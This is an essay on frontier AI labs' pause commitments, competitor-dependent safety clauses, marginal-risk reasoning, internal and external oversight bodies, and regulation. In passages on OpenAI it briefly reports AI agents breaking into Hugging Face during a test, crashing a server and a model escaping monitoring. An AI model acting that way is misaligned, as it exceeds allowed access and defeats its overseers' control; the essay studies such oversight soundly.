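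The AI Futures Project estimates that the 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Anthropic has only promised to try it, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85.

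### Whether the delay answers the critics

In April thezvi predicted that Anthropic would go on releasing models almost whatever the risk, and promised to admit a mistake if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The November delay meets part of that test. It is costly, and Anthropic began it without an accident or a government order. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, particularly with research continuing, but Amodei has said the delay will go on if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay is some evidence against the expectation that Anthropic would stop showing restraint once the duty ended.

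The delay does not resolve Habryka's objection, which concerns what people could rely on. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the pause commitment thought they knew when the company would stop. They now know that it stopped once, for reasons it announced afterwards, but they cannot use the delay to predict the next decision or to show that Anthropic should have stopped and did not.

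Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that it was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. To meet Adler's demand, Anthropic would have to publish the security and alignment standard its next model requires before deciding in January whether it has met that standard.

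## Rivals' conduct as a reason to relax or to stop

When Anthropic removed its duty to pause, it argued that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone. It now promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations that depend on what its rivals are doing. Two of OpenAI's commitments also depend on rivals, allowing it to weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless and obliging it to stop and help a rival that is careful.

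### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic argues at the start of its current policy that the risk that matters to society is the total from all AI developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

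The claim that total risk depends on every company's conduct applies more to misuse than to accidents. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model, so one company's strict safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model without them is available. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the harm came from OpenAI's own research, and rivals' carelessness did nothing to reduce it. A company that prevents such accidents reduces total risk regardless of what its rivals do.

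How much influence a company would lose by stopping is also debatable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, but he concedes in a footnote that it works to some extent for companies that are behind.

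Amodei wrote in September that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A company that stopped training larger models could still study them. But its findings would matter less as rivals moved on to newer systems, and it would eventually run short of money. The loss of influence and research is therefore a much stronger objection to a pause of several years than to one of a few months.

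Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices far from adequate, so he thinks their spread doesn't make up for the racing.

Stopping first is not necessarily a mistake, even if careless developers would then set the pace. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Anthropic's argument is weaker against a plan like this, because whoever pauses can start again. The plan suits a government better than a single company, which cannot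 negotiate a treaty and may lose its customers while it waits.

### An argument every developer can use

Every company can make Anthropic's argument at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, and a Chinese developer could say the same about the United States. Each may be right about what the others will do, but they would all still end up worse off.

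Many people inside the companies seem to see it this way. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further and said that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

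The argument also assumes that the company making it is the careful one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei warned about, while preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Commercial success gives a company's leaders a strong incentive to believe that the world is safer with them in the lead, though it does not show that the company is careless. Outsiders have little reason to accept that belief without independent evidence.

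### How small additions make a large total

Marginal risk reasoning applies the same argument to a single model. An invented case shows how it can go wrong. Six developers each have an independent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, which is 0.5% with strong safeguards and 2% with weaker, cheaper ones. They all start with strong safeguards, then relax them one after another, each citing the risk from the others.

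| Developers that have relaxed | Total yearly risk | Rise caused by the latest, in points | Rise relative to the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.5 | 49% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1.4 | 33% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 1.4 | 19% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 1.4 | 16% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 1.4 | 13% |

Each developer adds about 1.4 percentage points and can truthfully call that small, yet the total nearly quadruples. The excuse also becomes more plausible as more developers use it. The first developer to relax raises the total by half, while the last, doing the same thing, raises it by only 13%.

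With the same numbers, suppose all six have relaxed and one of them then stops altogether. If the other five behave as before, the total risk falls from 11.4% to 9.6%. Anthropic's argument that stopping would make the world less safe therefore holds only if the company's absence raises the risk from each of the others from 2% to more than about 2.4%. That could happen if its example and published research had been restraining them. But nobody has a good way to measure such an effect, and a company is likely to overestimate its own influence.

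Companies can limit this drift by comparing their models with the technology available at a fixed date instead of with the latest rival. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document for its legal duties, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with known biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under these rules, a rival's release cannot make a model's abilities look less dangerous, though it can still make weaker safeguards look acceptable.

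Anthropic's disclosure rules apply when it finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small. In its Risk Report, it must then explain how its models and protections compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small share plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

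The weak point is Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis, which treats the risks from other AI systems as "unavoidably posed". In the example, each developer could have avoided the risk it added, and only its rivals had to treat that risk as fixed.

### OpenAI's permission to adjust its safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has occurred, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also promises to share information to support its claim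 that they are more protective.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI may inconvenience many honest users by refusing the same help while hardly slowing an attacker. This holds only while the rival's model is as capable as OpenAI's and remains available. If the rival later repaired its safeguards, OpenAI's weaker safeguards would make its model the easier target, and the clause does not require OpenAI to restore them.

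The requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival also constrains OpenAI little. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of misuse attempts and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be more protective. Nearly all of the constraint therefore comes from the check on overall risk, which OpenAI carries out itself.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) cites two critics who saw the clause as part of a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that race was speeding up. Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the companies' decisions. In OpenAI's defence, the clause at least requires an announcement, whereas a company under such pressure could weaken its safeguards without telling anyone.

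Another passage in the same framework weakens that defence. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its factors include the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The group needs this information to estimate how much risk a release would add. But it could also accept weaker safeguards because of a rival during an ordinary review, where none of the four checks would apply.

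OpenAI could gather much of the evidence for an adjustment by buying access to a rival's product, or downloading open weights, and testing what the model can do and how often it refuses. It would be much harder to confirm how well a rival monitors accounts or what protections surround an unreleased model. An open-weight model would be the easiest to assess, because its developer has no way to monitor users.

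OpenAI has probably never used the clause, since announcing its use is one of the conditions and OpenAI has not done so. It justified releasing Astra by saying that the safeguards were sufficient, and did not cite a rival. The rules on accepting risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework* contain no exception for rivals' conduct. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, the model must wait for better safeguards. OpenAI decides what is acceptable under this framework too, but a regulator might still object to a relaxation that the older framework allows.

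Google DeepMind's version is broader and looser. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's competitor clauses are in Appendix A of its policy. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, and together the two leave a large gap.

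| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it must do |
|---|---|
| "Clear evidence" that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| "Strong evidence" that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
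| At least one of them cannot make that argument | No duty to delay |
| Too little to tell | Use its best judgement |

Under Anthropic's rules, a single careless rival is enough to remove the company's duty to delay. Anthropic has in effect written the collective action argument into those rules, including the claim that the least careful developer determines how fast the others move.

Requiring evidence about every close rival further weakens the duty. Suppose Anthropic had five such rivals and was 90% sure that each could make a strong case for safety. If those judgements were independent, it would be only 59% sure about all five (0.9⁵), which few people would call strong evidence.

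Anthropic and OpenAI put the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorous confirmation, so they stay in place if it knows little about its rivals. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so if it knows little, it may either go ahead or pause.

To show that it was far enough ahead, Anthropic would have to know what its rivals had built but not yet released. It also probably would not be far enough ahead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a rival a few months behind will presumably have such a model "soon".

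The remaining commitment applies to models of any ability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do so. OpenAI's system for cutting off a research model within 35 seconds might qualify. This commitment is the easiest of the three to trigger, because Anthropic could learn about such a protection from a rival's announcements. It is also the least demanding, because Anthropic does not have to delay anything while it catches up.

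Anthropic has not publicly invoked any of these commitments. It told investors in November that it might soon cross the research threshold, which would make the two stricter ones apply. But Amodei presented that month's training delay as voluntary, and did not base it on what rivals were doing.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fear, that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

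The promise's main advantage over the competitor clauses is that it reduces the number of developers racing without needing all of them to agree. But it also requires OpenAI to accept that another developer is both ahead and trustworthy, and either is hard to admit for a company that has spent years and billions of dollars competing.

Some of the evidence is public, including Anthropic's warning to investors and METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace, which suggest how quickly one rival is moving. But OpenAI would have to use it to estimate the probability that the rival will reach AGI, under a definition that covers most economically valuable work, and compare the rival's progress with its own. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that, he can say that no rival will reach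 AGI first.

Whether a project is "value-aligned" is even more open to judgement, since OpenAI did not say whose values count or who would assess them. Several companies might also meet the two-year trigger at once, and the Charter has no rule for choosing which one to help.

OpenAI has never announced that it was stopping to help a competitor. Its promise to do so is missing from the principles Altman published in April 2026. Yet the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring require the company to adopt the Charter, and the promise was still on its website in September. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had said little about how it now regards the promise. The group asked OpenAI to confirm it in the company's first annual report on its mission, and to describe what it had done to prepare.

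### What rivals can know about each other

Most of these commitments depend on facts that competitors normally hide. The simplest remedy would be for the companies to tell one another what they are building and how they protect it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks. But antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, and Felstead argues that fear of breaking it may deter companies from cooperating even when that would clearly help. An agreement by OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic would be an extreme case of the same problem.

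Companies have begun to make conditional offers in public. The legal publication Lawfare quotes one market leader as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer makes rivals' conduct a reason to stop, instead of the usual excuse to relax. It has no effect until somebody can verify what the rivals have done.

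Amodei proposes to solve this with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. He calls them the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and Anthropic has begun working with some. METR, for example, has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator working with two rivals could in principle confirm that both met a standard without revealing their secrets, if both companies allowed it.

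The companies would first need a standard. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared rules in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help identify when a model has reached a threshold. It did not say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. If the companies settled both points and let evaluators report the results, Anthropic could obtain the "strong evidence" about its rivals that would oblige it to match them.

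## Who decides whether the condition is met

Each frontier company rules on its own safeguards before a release, because no outside evaluator yet has the authority to make that ruling. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one other officer. Boards, committees and trustees can overrule them in some cases. Since January 2026, California has also been able to seek fines against a company that breaks its own published safety rules.

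### How OpenAI decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a release decision starts with staff reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it can ask for more tests. In doubtful cases, it also decides whether the framework covers a model.

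The group then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". That rule prevents a deadlock, but it lets Altman approve a release before his safety advisers have finished reviewing it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms and need its approval to stay on. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, so some might notice if Altman overruled it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to tell the public what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, and to describe the safeguards on any model above the High threshold. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

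The power to decide which models need a review matters as much as the review. At the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. An expert witness on nonprofits said that a board could not accept such conduct. The jury did not rule on the allegation, which remains unproven. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group would decide whether such a model needed a review, unless leadership acted without the group.

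The Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. The framework gives it "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which completed OpenAI's restructuring that October, strengthened the committee's position. It must remain a committee of the nonprofit, with a contractual right of approval over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. Its chair may attend the for-profit board's meetings but may not be a member of that board.

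### Two formal delays

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He also said that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

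This is rare public evidence of an overseer at a frontier company changing when a model came out. The informal delays may be the better sign, since a committee that asks for missing data is at least reading what it receives. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it cannot compare the committee's concerns with what the models later did.

Two formal requests in about two years could mean that the committee rarely objects, or that staff prepare carefully because they know it can object. A refusal by the company would have been more informative, because it would have tested whether a "request" from the committee is binding.

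The committee's role in later decisions is unclear. OpenAI cited concerns from its researchers when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026).

### Doubts about the committee's independence

In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director serving solely on the nonprofit's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October to name another. It had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

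The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive additional shares if the for-profit company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could bias the committee's decisions on releases. By law, however, directors deciding on safety may consider only the mission. A director may find it hard to follow that rule while sitting on another board that must also consider investors' interests.

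Those investors have some power over the for-profit board. Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but the other shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any twelve-month period by a two-thirds vote. They could therefore remove a director whose position on safety they opposed, although the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

The limits of the committee's authority are largely secret. The agreements require its powers to match its practice before the restructuring. A September 2024 document apparently describes that practice, but OpenAI has not published the document or the contract that contains the right of approval. The agreements define safety and security issues to include all actions and decisions of the committee's members, which makes it unclear what issues the committee may consider.

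### What the committee can know

The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's oversight role. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit staff and resources, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it has provided.

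A committee without its own staff depends on evidence from the company. Suppose the advisory group, the chief executive and the committee would each miss one dangerous model in five. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same dangerous model only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But suppose also that one staff report in ten omits the danger, and the three have no other source. The figure then rises to about 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), and adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same report would hardly lower it.

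Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has the team that gathers this evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

The Hugging Face break-in that month shows that staff can make important decisions before anyone consults a committee. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Staff made these decisions during research, when no release was pending. The committee's mandate covers model development, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier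 warnings. It has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

Some of the evidence did not exist. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes, said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. Giving the committee more powers would not have solved that problem, but a staff member assigned to ask which tests ran unmonitored might have found it.

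### How Anthropic decides

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any training or release that follows from it. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions under it, decides how to interpret it and receives reports that someone has broken it. In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, to the post. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer's conduct. This makes one well-informed person clearly responsible, but the same person helps to write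 the rules, apply them and judge whether the company kept them.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if an argument about Anthropic's small share of the total risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. The officer interprets the policy, so the officer would normally judge this first, and is also one of the two people whose decision would stand if approval were not required. A board member or trustee who disagreed could object after reading the report.

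The Trust has more influence through the board. When Anthropic described it in 2023, trustees had no financial stake in the company, chose their own successors and were due to elect a majority of the directors over time, so they can replace directors who neglect safety. But investors have some power over the overseers at both companies, and at Anthropic a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

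### Outside review of Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy goes further than OpenAI's by requiring outside review of heavily redacted reports on models able to automate AI research. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare a report heavily redacted. But the requirement applies only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the company's changing threshold for AI research.

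Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand a review of any report, public or private, regardless of the model's capabilities. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, because a company that picks its own can pick lenient ones. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers must not have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

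Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, redacted only as needed to comply with the law or preserve Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. METR needed this kind of access to disclose how close Anthropic's private estimate was to the research threshold.

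A reviewer cannot block a model. The review may also come too late to affect the decision, because the chief executive and the officer can approve the report before the reviewer has commented. Anthropic calls the process an experiment and says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. For now, a critical review can change what the company does only by embarrassing it or by persuading its staff, directors or trustees.

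OpenAI's trial with embedded assessors could eventually do a similar job. OpenAI has set protocols for access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors work inside the company, so they may see problems that never reach a written report.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils. Under the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and one or more corporate bodies approve it. The framework's examples of these bodies all belong to Google or Google DeepMind, and include the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg.

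Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, leaves the decision to an unnamed leadership team, which can approve a model, demand more tests or require stronger safeguards. Under the framework, Meta should withhold a model it rates as high risk and stop developing one it rates as critical. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could vote out any director who opposed him.

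| Who decides or oversees | Who appoints them | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | Staff reports on abilities and safeguards | Nothing on its own authority |
| OpenAI's chief executive | The board | The group's recommendation | Any release or training run |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Company processes, and reports it asks for | Any release; other powers unpublished |
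| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive; the policy names nobody for the officer | The full Risk Report and staff criticism | Any release or training run |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust elects directors; trustees choose their successors | The full report, usually after the decision | A report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
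| Google DeepMind's councils | Google and Google DeepMind | A response plan | The plan, by refusing approval |
| Meta's leadership team | Meta, which does not name the members | A risk assessment | Development or release |

### What outsiders can enforce

Customers, researchers and former employees generally cannot make these bodies act. Public officials can, within limits.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The company's senior executives must be available to meet them at least every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. These discussions are private, but the public should learn more from the annual report on OpenAI's mission that the agreements require. Not For Private Gain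 has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when and how the committee delayed models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

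SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This partly fills a gap left by voluntary commitments. A company could break the law by citing a catastrophic danger it knew to be imaginary or by knowingly overstating its safeguards. To prove either, an official would need evidence of what the company believed.

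New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The final version omits that ban, so New York, like California, mainly holds companies to the rules they write for themselves.

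The European Union can go further. Since August 2026 the AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents, test general-purpose models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine it up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An accompanying code of practice asks companies to explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and usually to obtain an outside evaluation before release. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

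The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that the exemption covers accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved unreleased models. The state laws and the OpenAI committee's mandate cover more of this pre-market work, but carry much smaller penalties or none.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate, voluntary document. Not For Private Gain called the legal framework a "watered-down version" of the voluntary one.

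| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant agents that push the limits of capability | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight |
| Critical capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No express duty to halt |
| Outside testing | Required if OpenAI thinks it warranted and can arrange it | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
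| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Gives recommendations "as available and appropriate" |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Outside the framework since 2025 | Included, with an "exploratory" approach |

SB 53 requires companies to address catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and gives a model getting around oversight as one example. OpenAI's legal framework mentions only that example. This difference matters most because OpenAI's worst known accident happened during testing.

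The voluntary and legal frameworks differ less on outside testing than the critics suggest. The voluntary framework says OpenAI "will" work with outside testers, but only when the company considers a test warranted and feasible, so it could decline under either framework. The legal framework is also stricter in some ways. It covers much smaller disasters and includes manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the voluntary one. It also requires OpenAI to publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

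OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach and says that the legal framework applies the relevant parts to specific obligations. OpenAI argues that the voluntary document needs its own definitions because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks as well as describe current practice. This is reasonable, since a company that could be fined over every experimental safeguard would have reason to stop announcing them. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for its legal duties.

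Even so, OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model, which it had to interpret when Astra arrived, appears only in the document that is harder to enforce. California might be able to act against a knowingly false statement about that promise under its ban on misleading claims. If OpenAI openly changed the promise or read it narrowly, the state would have much weaker grounds to act.

The lawyers also have a larger role in the legal framework, since OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating it. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which does not clearly give either a veto. The Irish board also oversees risk under the framework for the European Union, so European and Californian regulators may have to question different directors about the same model.

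### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, may soon add another check. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

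The auditors will therefore start before they have a common standard to apply. How useful they are will depend largely on what that standard covers. If they check only that a safety committee met and kept minutes, they could approve a company whose committee saw the wrong evidence. They could find out whether the company's stated reason matched what it knew if they can choose a past release, read the original test results and question the staff. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that disliked its auditor's findings might be able to change auditors or withdraw.

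### When a state says its security is at stake

Governments have long faced a similar problem in trade law. The security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty first signed in 1947, lets a state break its trade promises by taking any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception applies to nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

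Some governments read "it considers" to mean that each state alone judges its own claim. On that reading, a country could block a rival's steel or fruit by citing security, and no one could challenge the decision. The opposite reading is also a problem, because few governments would let trade lawyers in Geneva decide how to defend their country.

A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on the question in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the exception and argued that the panel had no power to examine its claim. The panel held that it had this power, and that the exception left some questions for the state to decide and others for the panel.

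| Question | Who decides | A similar question for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel, on the facts | Had the model crossed a threshold named in advance? |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Did the company act while the danger existed? |
| Which security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith and with enough detail | What harm did the company fear? |
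| Could the action plausibly protect them? | The panel, by a lenient test | Could withholding the model plausibly reduce that harm? |
| Was the action necessary? | The state | Was withholding it the right response? |

The panel ruled for Russia. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014, and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to that emergency. It also held that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more fully a state must explain its security interests.

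Even under this lenient review, a bad claim can fail. In 2020 another WTO panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster after the two countries cut ties. The panel accepted that the emergency was real and that preventing the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly protect Saudi security. It rejected the same defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service that was copying the broadcaster's programmes, because it saw no connection to Saudi security.

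The WTO system is weaker at making states comply. In 2022 panels rejected the American claim that a worldwide steel surplus was an emergency that justified tariffs. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions. It also appealed to a body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so it could keep the tariffs despite losing.

### What an equivalent for AI would need

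Trade panels can review security claims because the treaty lists the situations in which a state may make one. The publishing clause in OpenAI's Charter has no such list. A company could use the capability thresholds in its safety framework as the list, and promise to state which threshold it is relying on whenever it withholds something.

The company would also have to record its reasons when it acts. A reviewer could then apply the 2019 panel's rule that a less obvious danger needs a fuller explanation. For example, the company would have to explain much less if its model had broken into a browser than if it were acting on a general worry about superintelligence. The reviewer would need to see all the evidence, including anything too dangerous to publish, and be free to publish a conclusion. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers come close to allowing this.

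The commitments don't provide for a judge the company cannot refuse, or give anyone the right to complain. At the WTO, a state that has lost trade can bring a case. A developer who built a business on open weights, or an employee who relied on a promise to pause, has no such right against an AI company. A law or a contract could give certain groups that right. It could perhaps be limited to asking whether a company's reason was plausible, so that competitors could not use it to extract secrets or force a dangerous release.

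The lenient test, which accepts any plausible fear, suits only claims that a model should be withheld. If a reviewer wrongly accepts such a claim, outsiders usually lose some research, money or convenience. Wrongly accepting a claim that safeguards are good enough to release a dangerous model could kill people, so a reviewer should ask for positive evidence that the safeguards work.

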